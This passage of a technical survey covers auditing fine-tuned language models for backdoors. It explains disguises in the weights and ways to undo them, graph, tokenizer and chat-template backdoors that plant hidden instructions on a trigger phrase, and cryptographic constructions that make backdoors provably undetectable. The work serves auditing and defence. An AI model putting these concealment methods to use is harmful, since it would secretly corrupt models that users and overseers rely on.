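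In that model the writers' ΔW was exactly zero and had no leading directions, so the 261st place presumably reflects arbitrary directions that the software returns for a matrix of zeros. If arbitrary directions can put a whale word in 261st place, the reordered model's 101st place is poor evidence that any of the backdoor's signal survived.

An auditor can close this gap by searching the readers' input directions, as Khilar's scan does. Petrowitsch and colleagues have a similar search but report no result from it for this model.

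### A disguise that gives itself away

Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that shuffling a model's hidden dimensions would evade their monitor, but say the size of the weight difference would reveal the shuffle. The arithmetic supports this, since no ordinary fine-tune in these experiments changed the weights by anywhere near 141%, or even by the 2% that comes from swapping two units. However, the auditor has to check the size before adjusting for it. Khilar's improved test for the presence of a backdoor rescales every delta to the typical clean size, which would remove this evidence.

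A large ΔW shows that someone rearranged the weights, but not that they added a backdoor. Rearranging can have a legitimate purpose. *GaugeQuant*, for example, looks for changes of basis that make a model easier to store at low precision, and people who merge models sometimes reorder one model's weights to match another's.

Unlike reorderings, rescalings and rotations can be as small as the attacker likes. If the rescaling factors differ from 1 by only about 0.1%, ΔW stays about as large as in an untampered fine-tune, and the size check finds nothing. But such a small change also hides little. If it acted like random noise, it would hide only very weak directions, and a strong backdoor direction would remain visible.

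### Matching the units again

The auditor can often undo the disguise. Suppose a fine-tune changes the first unit's reader row in the small network from (2, 1) to (2, 1.1) and the second's from (0, 3) to (0.1, 3), and the attacker then swaps the units. To match the units, the auditor takes the dot product of every base row with every suspect row.

| | Suspect row 1: (0.1, 3) | Suspect row 2: (2, 1.1) |
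|---|---|---|
| Base row 1: (2, 1) | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Base row 2: (0, 3) | 9.0 | 3.3 |

Pairing the rows in order gives a total of 3.2 + 3.3 = 6.5, and pairing them crosswise gives 5.1 + 9.0 = 14.1, so the crosswise pairing is the better match. The pairing with the largest total also has the smallest squared difference, because reordering doesn't change the lengths of the rows. Matching reduces the norm of the reader's ΔW from 3.9 to 0.14, leaving only the two changes of 0.1 that the fine-tune made.

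Trying every pairing is infeasible with thousands of units. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^3498 equivalent orderings for a network with just three layers of 512 units. But finding the best pairing is a standard task called the linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in polynomial time (*Model Merging*, 2026).

Ainsworth and colleagues wanted to align networks trained separately from different random starting points. In their setting, each matrix lies between two layers of reordered units, so the order chosen for one layer affects the next. They prove that finding the best overall match is NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their approximate method fixes all layers but one, finds the best order for that layer, and repeats this across the layers until the match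 stops improving. It usually took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

An auditor of a disguised fine-tune has an easier problem. Each MLP's hidden units appear only in that MLP's own matrices, so if the residual stream keeps its order, the auditor can solve a separate assignment problem for each layer. If the attacker has reordered the stream too, the auditor can first match the columns of the embedding matrix, whose rows belong to known tokens. Matching weight rows are also easy to recognize. A row that has changed by 0.1% has a cosine similarity of more than 0.99999 with its original, whereas for two unrelated rows of 4,096 random numbers it is typically about 0.016.

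Reordering and rescaling by powers of two involve no rounding, so a correct match restores the attacker's original file exactly. For the reordered whale model, that file is the ordinary whale backdoor, and the J++ readout would again put a whale word first. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not attempt this step, but the result follows from the arithmetic if the match is correct.

Other symmetries leave something behind. The table lists what an auditor could do about each.

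| Disguise | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered hidden units or heads | Match them to the base model | Nothing |
| Paired matrices rescaled | Compare the lengths of matching rows | Nothing for powers of two, otherwise rounding errors |
| New coordinates between a head's value and output matrices | Fit the change of coordinates, or compare the products of the two matrices | Rounding errors |
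| New coordinates for queries and keys under RoPE | Fit one rotation and one scale per pair of coordinates | Rounding errors |
| Features moved from one layer to another | No standard method | Unknown |

In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding each weight after a rotation adds an error of roughly 0.15% of the matrix's norm. That is slightly larger than the entire weight change from a clean fine-tune in Khilar's experiments. The errors are spread over thousands of directions, so strong changes should still be detectable, but weak ones might not be.

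An auditor can compare products of matrices without finding the change of coordinates. A head's value and output matrices always appear multiplied together, and their product is the same in any coordinates. But the auditor then needs a detector built for products, and the detectors described so far work on single matrices. Khilar tried a statistic based on the query–key product without success, then found a bug in it, and considers the idea untested.

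Ainsworth and colleagues mention moving features between layers as a further symmetry but do not show how to reverse it. They also construct a pair of networks that no reordering can align in the way their merging requires, and they attribute the success of matching partly to the kinds of networks that ordinary training tends to produce. Weights that an attacker builds by hand need not be of those kinds.

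### Fingerprints that ignore the arrangement

Researchers tracing a model's origin face the same disguises, because someone who copies a model may rearrange it to hide the theft. They often use a *fingerprint*, a short summary of a model that survives such changes. HuRef, which *ImF* (2025) describes, identifies a model's base by the directions of its parameter vectors, which stay stable after the initial training. *SELF* uses singular values and eigenvalues. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values. On OPT-1.3B, the fingerprint changed by 0.0049 when *SELF* reordered the model, and by at most 0.0259 under changes of basis in the first eight layers.

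Published results don't always agree on how well such summaries hold up. *REEF* (2024) reports that ICS, a similarity score built from terms meant to be invariant, dropped almost to zero when the columns of the weight matrices were reordered. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested ICS on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B under reorderings of the MLP units, the attention layers, the residual stream and all of them together, and found it stable. The results may differ because the two experiments reordered different things. An invariant keeps its value only if the matching matrices change together, which is also what keeps the model working. *REEF*'s own fingerprint compares internal states instead of weights, and its similarity stayed at 1.

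A fingerprint can't replace the search for a backdoor, since it has to recognise backdoored descendants as well as clean ones. What it gives the auditor is the name of the base model to align with. (How similar two models must be before one can infer descent is a statistical question of its own.)

### Has anyone tested detection after realignment?

The closest work is on detecting backdoors in large collections of small models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) trains a linear classifier on the weights of clean and poisoned networks, after subtracting the weights of a reference model where one is available. Separately trained networks have their units in different orders, so the method sorts the weights first. With this step, it performed well on several benchmarks, including those of TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection.

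Sorting is cruder than matching because it discards the positions of the weights. The reader in the small example and its swapped version both contain the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3, but so does a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), which computes something else. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists this loss of positional information as the method's drawback. The classifier also needs many labelled examples, and the disorder it had to overcome arose by accident during training rather than from a deliberate attempt at disguise.

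There seems to be no published test in which an auditor realigns a deliberately disguised language model with its base and runs a backdoor detector on the result, against an attacker who knows the matching procedure. The components of such a test exist. For example, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) aligns large transformers and accounts for the symmetries inside attention heads. But nobody has measured how much of a backdoor's signal is left after an attacker combines several disguises, adds rounding errors and moves some features between layers.

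The auditor may not need to work out the rearrangement unaided. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 produces a file in Llama 3.1's own arrangement, so a publisher who really did fine-tune it already has one. If they rearranged the file later for some technical reason, they can supply the earlier version or the exact transformation, which the auditor can reverse and check. The auditor can insist on this and refuse any checkpoint that doesn't line up with its stated base. The attacker then has to hide the backdoor in a ΔW of ordinary size, using the methods of the previous two sections.

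## The case that the tampering lies outside the weights

A released model includes more than weights. Running it also requires a *computation graph*, which specifies the operations and their order, and a *tokenizer*, which turns text into numbers. Most chat models come with a template that arranges a conversation in the format used in training, and a configuration file that sets details such as the number of layers. Some publishers also add their own code.

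The case that tampering shows in the weights rested on the assumption that the suspect and the base model carry out the same calculations on the same tokens, so that only ΔW can explain a difference in their answers. An attacker can break that assumption by changing the calculations or the tokens instead of the weights. The model can then have a backdoor even though every weight matches the base model's and ΔW is exactly zero.

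### A trigger detector in the graph

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put a backdoor into the graph of an image classifier. They added a side path that runs from the input image to a layer near the end and contains no trainable weights. For each small region of the image, the side path computes one score that is high near white pixels and another that is high near black pixels, then multiplies them. The product is large only where both colours occur close together, as in the trigger, a 3 by 3 checkerboard in a corner. A large product overwhelms the other input to the last layers and ruins the prediction.

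On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best of 50 such models classified 80.2% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 81.4% for an unmodified network. The best model's accuracy fell to 10.0% with the trigger, the same as guessing.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues then discarded all the weights of a backdoored network and retrained it from random values on photographs of celebrities. The backdoor still worked. In one set of examples, the checkerboard made the network identify everyone as Will Smith. The same procedure removed the handcrafted weight edits of Hong and colleagues, because those edits existed only in the weights.

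This first design had weaknesses. The side path sometimes produced small values on ordinary images, which cost a little accuracy, and the attacker could spoil a prediction but not choose it. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed both limits by building detectors for any pattern out of simple logic gates, which they made from ordinary network operations. One of their constructions has the output

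f*(x) = f(x) · (1 − d(x))

where f is the original network and d(x) is 1 if the input contains the trigger and, in almost every other case, 0. Without the trigger, the network behaves as before. With it, the output is zero whatever the weights are, so no amount of retraining can remove the backdoor.

An attacker can therefore add the detector to a finished model without changing any weights. Adding it before training doesn't change the weights either if no training image contains the trigger, because d is then always 0 and training proceeds as it would without the detector. Langford and colleagues confirmed this by training networks with and without backdoors from the same random seed, and the resulting weights were identical to the last bit. All twelve designs they tried worked on every triggered image without reducing ordinary accuracy, and six needed no more than nine extra lines of code.

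### Graph backdoors in language models

Developers often convert a finished model to ONNX, a file format that stores the model's graph of operations together with its weights. The security company HiddenLayer (2024) announced a way to plant backdoors in this graph, which it called ShadowLogic. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) applies the method to language models. When a prompt begins with the trigger phrase, the graph switches off the model's safeguards by adding a vector to its internal state. The paper reports a success rate above 60% on Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, with the added operations arranged to look like normal ones. HiddenLayer says such backdoors survive fine-tuning and conversion to other formats.

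The vector has to be stored somewhere, so an auditor may be able to find it. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, built a similar backdoor for models that take both images and text. They computed a model's average internal state on ordinary prompts and on prompts showing the behaviour they wanted, and used the difference as the vector. Two models described every harmful image in the tests as harmless when the trigger was present, and their accuracy was unchanged when it was absent.

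Briglia and colleagues store the vector as a bias, a list of numbers that a layer adds to its result. The bias is stored with the weights, but the base model has no matching array to subtract from it. A program that compares only the matrices found in both files would skip the bias and report a ΔW of zero. The auditor should first check that both files contain the same arrays, with the same names and shapes. An attacker could get past that check by writing the numbers into the graph or the code as constants.

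People who read the code often miss such additions. Langford and colleagues asked 11 machine-learning practitioners to review model definitions, and the practitioners flagged the backdoors as suspicious in 37% of cases. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of two models. Eight preferred the backdoored version of one model, and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other. Nobody raised a security concern. After a warning that a backdoor might be present, one participant found it in one of the models, and nobody found it in the other.

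These studies are small, and the participants had only minutes. They also had to judge the code by reading it. The backdoor changed 1% to 1.5% of each file, so an auditor with the base model's code could use a program to list the altered lines. The auditor would still have to work out what those lines do.

### Reaching other users' data

Servers usually process requests from several users together, in a *batch*, to make better use of the hardware. The graph is supposed to keep the requests separate. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) added a few operations to it that break this separation when one request contains a trigger. The attacker can then replace another user's answer ("set"), receive a copy of it ("get"), or push the model's internal state in a chosen direction ("steer").

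The first two attacks copy memory from one place in the batch to another, so they always work once triggered. They don't reveal what the other user typed, but steering can make the model repeat the prompt in its answer. Steering did this in 88% to 100% of tests on three language models, with the best layer chosen for each.

Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program that can prove that a graph keeps users' data separate. It numbers the users in the batch and records, for every value in the graph, the lowest and highest user number that could have affected it. A value that depends only on user 3 has the label (3, 3). If an operation combines it with data from user 5, the label becomes (3, 5). Later operations can only widen this range, so mixed data can never regain a single-user label. If every part of user 3's answer still has the label (3, 3), no other user's input can have affected it.

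The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, because the proof covers every possible input value. Of 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face, the program proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269. The leaks, apparently accidental, came from an operation that rounds numbers on a scale set by the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. The program reached neither verdict on the remaining 1,050 files. It needs fixed array sizes, a known batch layout and a rule for every operation in the graph.

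Each proof holds only for the input sizes that the program checked, so a backdoor that activates at another size could go undetected. The proofs also don't rule out a backdoor that responds to a user's own prompt, since such a backdoor never mixes data from two users.

### Comparing graphs, or replacing them

If the base model is available in the same format, the auditor can compare the two graphs operation by operation. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest looking for a path from input to output that has no trainable weights, because their backdoor needs one to survive retraining. This check is less helpful for a language model, which has some legitimate paths of this kind. For example, the input determines which positions each attention layer can attend to.

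Graph comparison also produces false alarms. Conversion tools merge and rename operations to make a model run faster, so two untampered copies of a model can have quite different graphs. If the publisher states which tool and version it used, exporting the base model with the same ones removes most of these differences. Security vendors list architectural backdoors as a threat, for instance in JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* and Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200*. But according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark contains labelled examples of malicious structures, so it is hard to say how well any scanner works.

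Replacing the graph is often easier than inspecting it. The auditor can extract the suspect model's weights and run them in the base model's own code, which removes any detector in the supplied graph, even one the auditor hadn't noticed. Retraining, by contrast, can remove a backdoor from the weights but leaves the graph unchanged.

An auditor can't replace the supplied graph with the base model's code when the publisher has changed the architecture for a good reason, such as adding an image encoder, because that code can't run the new weights. The auditor can still monitor the supplied graph while it runs. Briglia and colleagues measured how much the direction of a model's internal state changes from each layer to the next, and flagged inputs that produced unusual patterns. On one model, the monitor caught all 500 triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. On another, it caught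 92.4% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. Like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, it can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

### Remapped tokens

A tokenizer gives each token an ID number, which determines the embedding row the model looks up. The model outputs IDs, and the tokenizer turns them back into text. The weights don't record which token each row stands for, so editing the tokenizer file can change what the rows mean without changing the weights.

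| Text | ID in the base tokenizer | ID in the suspect's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| approve | 812 | 940 |
| reject | 940 | 812 |

Suppose a bank's model reads a loan application and outputs token 812. The base tokenizer decodes that token as "approve", but the suspect model's tokenizer decodes it as "reject". This swap would affect every use of the two words, so somebody would soon notice. An attacker could create something closer to a backdoor by adding a rare string to the vocabulary and giving it the ID of an unrelated token, so that the model misreads only prompts containing that string.

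The rules for splitting words matter too. Many tokenizers build tokens by repeatedly merging frequent pairs, and removing one merge splits a word into pieces unfamiliar to the model. *Broken-Token* (2025) notes that unusual splits can make a model's behaviour unpredictable.

*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes an attack on models that adopt another model's vocabulary. In one example, the model gave a sensible answer about Scottish independence, then added one extra token, which appeared on screen as a tracking tag. The attack works on the token's ID, so the attacker can make the tokenizer print any string for that ID, including invisible characters.

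A file comparison is well suited to detecting this kind of tampering. A program can compare every vocabulary entry with the base model's in moments, even though there may be 100,000 or more, and can also check the merge rules and any steps that clean up the text. The auditor can also run the same texts through both tokenizers and compare the IDs. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to find inputs that confuse a tokenizer. But a sample of texts would probably miss a rare string, so this test can't replace the full file comparison.

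Honest publishers sometimes extend a model's vocabulary, for instance to handle another language or to mark calls to outside software. The auditor can check that the old entries have kept their IDs, and can then read through the new ones. Each genuinely new token also needs a new embedding row, which has no ΔW because the base model has no matching row.

### Programs that write the prompt

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing who wrote each part. The *chat template*, a small program usually written in Jinja2, produces that text. It can contain conditions and loops, and it runs every time someone sends a message, before the model processes the text.

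Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, used a condition in a chat template as a backdoor. The change, which takes fewer than ten lines, makes the template check whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If it does, the template puts a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, in the position reserved for the operator's instructions. Otherwise, the prompt is identical to the one the original template would have produced.

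In the first experiment, the trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues asked each of 18 models 500 factual questions. The table shows the average and some individual results.

| Model | Accuracy, original template | Accuracy, altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
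| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.8% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Neither the phrase nor the altered template made much difference alone. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. Asked who wrote *1984*, for example, one model named Aldous Huxley. The attack depends on the model obeying the instruction, and Fogel and colleagues found that models that followed instructions more faithfully were easier to exploit. Among the Llama models, the largest was affected most.

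In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models included it in about 90% of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment, and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it when either the backdoor or the trigger was absent.

The same method worked on agents, which are models that operate software on a user's behalf. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent fake card details to a server run by the researchers and then completed the purchase as usual. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the altered template made Mistral 8B follow the attacker's instruction 83% of the time. One defence reduced this to 36%, but it also left the agent unable to complete any of its legitimate tasks.

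Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and the site's security scans raised no warning. Those scans look for malware, files that run code when opened, and known flaws in model formats. A template is ordinary text and matches none of these. Hugging Face replied to the researchers in June 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, said users are responsible for deciding which models to trust.

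The risk is greatest with GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file. Volunteers often make these files instead of the model's original developer, so many users get the template from someone else. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A platform could have people review all of those templates, then flag any upload with a new one.

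### Reading and rendering a template

An auditor can run the suspect's template on test conversations and compare the resulting prompts with those from the base model's template. This is more likely to expose tampering if the model, rather than the template, checks for the trigger. In *BadTemplate* (2026), the template adds the same hidden instruction to every prompt and the model reacts when the trigger appears, so a single test conversation would expose the instruction. The template of Fogel and colleagues produces the same prompts as the base model's template unless a conversation includes the trigger, so thousands of tests could all pass.

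Comparing the text of the two templates finds both kinds, because the extra lines are there whether or not anything activates them. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they note that its main weakness is that many organisations change templates for good reasons. The comparison would also flag a publisher who added a company's instructions, support for new tools or a safety reminder.

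Fogel and colleagues therefore suggest scanning for templates that loop over the messages, test for particular words in what the user wrote, and insert an instruction when those words appear. They say that such a scan would have caught the poisoned files in their evaluation, but that an attacker could disguise the pattern, for example by encoding the trigger. A stricter auditor could reject any template that examines the content of messages, but that would also exclude some legitimate templates, such as those that find and remove the reasoning in a model's earlier replies.

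Even so, a changed template is much easier to judge than a changed weight matrix. It is usually at most a few hundred lines of readable text, and the publisher can explain each difference. If an explanation isn't convincing, the auditor can use the base model's template instead, though a model fine-tuned on a different format may then perform worse.

### Code that runs when the model loads

Some repositories include Python files that define the model, usually because its architecture is too new for the standard software. A user who agrees to run them gives the publisher's code the same access as any other program they start. That code could copy files or passwords, or alter the weights in memory after loading them. An auditor who compares the files would then find no difference, even though the running model differs from the one in the file. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large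 Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists code that executes at load time among the risks of public model hubs.

For a long time, even a weight file could run commands when opened, because the usual PyTorch format relied on Python's pickle system, which allows this. Newer formats such as safetensors store only arrays of numbers and their labels, so opening one doesn't run anything the publisher wrote. But the weights can still contain a backdoor, and the same repository can still contain a tampered tokenizer, template or Python file.

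Until a fix in 2024, a malicious template could also run code and take over a computer through llama-cpp-python, a popular program for GGUF models, because the program didn't restrict what templates could do. Fogel and colleagues note that the fix doesn't stop their attack, which uses only features every template needs. Running a model in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, protects the computer but doesn't stop an attack from changing the model's answers. Langford and colleagues assumed their victim used a sandbox, and the graph backdoor still worked.

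The auditor can compare every code file in the repository with the base model's version. A fine-tune of a well-known model rarely needs its own code, so the simplest test is to load the weights without it. If that fails because the architecture is new, someone has to review the code, and the two user studies suggest that this review is unreliable without a trusted version for comparison.

### Putting the weights into trusted parts

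The auditor can combine all these replacements by taking only the weights from the suspect model and the graph, tokenizer, template, configuration and code from the base model. Any difference between the two models' answers must then come from ΔW, but ΔW is no easier to interpret.

The method works best for a plain fine-tune, whose weights should run normally with the base model's code and configuration. If they don't, the publisher has changed something besides the weights and should be able to say what. A changed configuration value can matter as much as a changed line of code, since it may alter how the model handles long inputs or which program file loads it. Usually only a few values have changed, so an auditor can check each one.

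The result applies only to the combination that the auditor tested. Most people download the publisher's whole package and run it unchanged, including its template and tokenizer. A verdict on the weights protects them only if they use the same trusted parts as the auditor, or if the auditor has also examined the publisher's versions and recorded which files the verdict covers, for instance by their hashes.

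## The cryptographic case that detection is impossible

If an auditor runs the suspect's weights with trusted code, tokenizer and template, any remaining tampering must be in ΔW. Each test described so far fails against some attacker, but a better test might succeed. Cryptographers have tried to rule this out by proving that no feasible test exists for certain backdoors.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to get the loan approved. The bank wants to know whether such a key exists. The key works on any input and changes it only slightly, so the backdoor has no fixed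 trigger phrase.

### What the proofs promise

The proofs cover every test that runs in *polynomial time*, whereas an experiment can show only that particular tests fail. A test runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Two ways of producing models are computationally indistinguishable if every such test's advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows. The attacker can usually raise n by making the model larger.

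Nobody can check all these tests one by one, so cryptographers use a *reduction*. They start from a problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently, such as deciding whether a table of numbers is pure noise or noise with a hidden pattern. They then give a recipe that turns any such table into a model. If the table is pure noise, the model follows exactly the same distribution as clean models, and if the table has a hidden pattern, the model follows exactly the same distribution as backdoored ones.

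Anyone with a good backdoor detector could solve the original problem by converting the table into a model, running the detector and answering "pattern" when it reports tampering. This program would have the same advantage at finding patterns as the detector has at finding backdoors, so a feasible detector with that advantage can't exist if no feasible program can achieve it on the original problem.

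The conclusion depends on the underlying problems being hard, which nobody has proved. It also applies only to the two distributions in the proof, so the choice of clean models matters as much as the choice of backdoor. Finally, it describes what happens as n grows. A backdoor that is undetectable in a large enough model may be easy to detect in a small one, just as small numbers are easy to factor even though factoring is hard in general.

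### A trigger that nobody else can find

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple checksum. Suppose an input is a list of several thousand numbers, divided into 100 groups. The attacker secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each group. An added part of the network counts the non-negative numbers in each group and overrides the model's answer if all 100 counts match the attacker's choices.

An input chosen independently of the list matches it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so testing on ordinary data will almost certainly never trigger the backdoor. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group. But anyone who reads the network can recover the list and use the backdoor too.

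A *digital signature* removes this weakness. The owner of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check signatures but can't forge them. The attacker builds the public key into the network, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, it overrides the network's normal answer. Even someone who has all the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, because each signature is valid for only one message.

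This works for any model. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on this assumption or a stronger one.

The guarantee concerns the trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that someone who examines the network may still be able to tell that it has a backdoor, because they made no effort to disguise the signature check. In a comparison with a base model, the check would show up as units with no counterpart or as a large change to existing units. The auditor could then reject the file without making it misbehave. But extensive testing, even guided by the weights, can fail to trigger the backdoor, so passing such tests does not show that a model is clean.

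Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into a somewhat larger one that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. But an auditor who ran one training step on such a model would see that no weight had moved, which would be a warning sign.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

To hide a backdoor from an auditor who reads every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to networks whose weights are partly random. *Random Fourier features* is a method for training a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes the dot product of the input x with a random vector g, adds a random offset b, and applies a cosine. The network's answer is

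h(x) = sign of [ w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + … ]

Training sets only the output weights w. The vectors g keep their random values, which honest developers draw from a normal distribution.

The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by a whole number of turns plus about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose g·x + b is 0.10 for one unit and g·k is 3.5. Adding k raises the total from 0.10 to 3.60, which changes the cosine from 0.81 to −0.81. Since every term changes sign, so does the sum, and the network gives the opposite answer.

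The vectors g now lie in thin parallel layers, like a stack of pancakes. The layers are visible along the direction of k, but along nearly any other direction the vectors look like ordinary random ones. The problem of telling these layered vectors from random ones is called *continuous learning with errors* (CLWE). An efficient solution to it would let a quantum computer efficiently solve problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, or lattices. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on such problems being hard. Any efficient method that detected this backdoor, including a test based on singular values, would therefore undermine that encryption.

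Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It depends on a different problem, Sparse PCA, as does the next construction.

In both cases the attacker trains on the client's data with the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the client demanded a cryptographic proof that the training procedure was followed, the attacker could still insert the backdoor unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

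The Fourier backdoor is provably hidden, but it gives its owner no power that others lack. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain k. Bogdanov and colleagues add that an outsider who doesn't know k can efficiently produce inputs that fool the model even more effectively.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) implements the construction with standard scientific software. On inputs of 64 numbers, the backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time and a clean one 68.4%. Adding the secret key to the inputs reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers. This rose to at least 99.8% when the researchers forced the dot products closer to the halfway points. A random key reversed about 49%, so almost any shift of this kind reduced these classifiers to guessing.

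The team ran three tests on the weights, including a search for unusually large singular values, and three on the models' outputs. None found a significant difference between the backdoored and clean models. In ten further settings, with inputs of up to 128 numbers, a test of the weights and a test of the outputs again found nothing. All of these tests were general-purpose, and none searched for the secret direction. Collins and colleagues do not claim that CLWE is hard at such small sizes. Their experiments show that the backdoor is easy to build and that routine statistical tests miss it, but the claim that nothing could find it still depends entirely on the proof.

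### Networks that nobody can read

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to general networks using *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The method treats a network as a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The most plausible practical reason to obfuscate a model is to protect trade secrets and private training data.

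*Indistinguishability obfuscation* makes a precise promise. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no feasible test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A backdoored network differs from the clean one on some inputs, so the promise doesn't cover it directly, but a standard cryptographic argument gets around this in two steps:

- Add to the clean network a check that scrambles part of the input and compares the result with a fixed number that no input can produce. The check never succeeds, so the network's function is unchanged and obfuscation hides the addition.
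- Replace that number with one that a secret input does produce. With a suitable scrambling function, nobody can tell the two numbers apart, and the secret input now opens the backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that their backdoor is undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights. Seeing someone use the backdoor doesn't help anyone else use it. They assume that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. For language models they also need a *steganographic function*, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, because an attacker can't change a sentence by a tiny amount the way they can change the last digits of a number.

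They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues call them inefficient and far from practical. The clean models in the proof are also obfuscated, so the theorem shows that a backdoored obfuscated network can be hidden among clean obfuscated networks, but not among ordinary fine-tunes. The weights of an obfuscated network would encode scrambled logic gates, and there is no reason to expect them to match the shapes of Llama's matrices, let alone their values. An auditor with the base model would see immediately that the file was not a plain fine-tune and could reject it without deciding whether it contained a backdoor.

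### A backdoor added to trained weights

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to an audit by weight comparison. The attacker changes the last, fully connected layers of a trained image classifier. The proof of undetectability covers an auditor who knows the original weights.

It depends on *Sparse PCA*, a problem named after principal component analysis. The solver receives t vectors of d numbers each. Either all the numbers are independent standard normal noise, or the vectors vary more than usual along one hidden direction s. This direction is a unit vector with only k nonzero entries, and the variance along it is 1 + θ instead of 1. In symbols, the task is to tell

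N(0, I) from N(0, I + θssᵀ)

Someone who knew s could measure the variance along it and see the excess. Without s, there are far too many directions to try, but a simple test is to measure the variance at each of the d positions separately. If the nonzero entries of s are equal in size, the variance at those k positions is 1 + θ/k. Estimates from t vectors fluctuate by chance, and the largest of the d fluctuations is roughly 2√(log d / t), so the test works when θ/k is well above √(log d / t).

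The hardness assumption is that no efficient method does appreciably better than guessing when θ/k is far below that boundary and k is at most √d. Computer scientists believe this because such a method would also solve the *planted clique* problem, in which one has to detect a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network of people. (Choudhary and colleagues write that both of Goldwasser's white-box constructions depend on Sparse PCA, but the Fourier one depends on CLWE.)

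Each output unit of a layer has its own column of weights w. For the columns they change, Choudhary and colleagues define two models:

| Model | Column of weights |
|---|---|
| Clean reference | w + η |
| Backdoored | w + η + ξs |

Here η is random noise with standard deviation τ in every entry, ξ is a single random number with standard deviation σ, and s is the secret sparse direction, which is the same for every column in the layer. The trigger is a faint pattern, computed in advance, that moves the layer's input along s. Each unit's output then shifts in proportion to its ξ, and the attacker gives the largest ξ to the class they want the model to choose. Ordinary images have only a small component along s, so the change should affect them much less.

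An auditor with the base model can subtract w from every column. This leaves η in the clean case and η + ξs in the backdoored case. Dividing by τ gives exactly the two cases of Sparse PCA, with θ = σ²/τ². The reduction reverses these steps by multiplying each Sparse PCA vector by τ and adding it to a column of the base model. Knowing the base model gives a detector no advantage, because the reduction could supply those weights itself.

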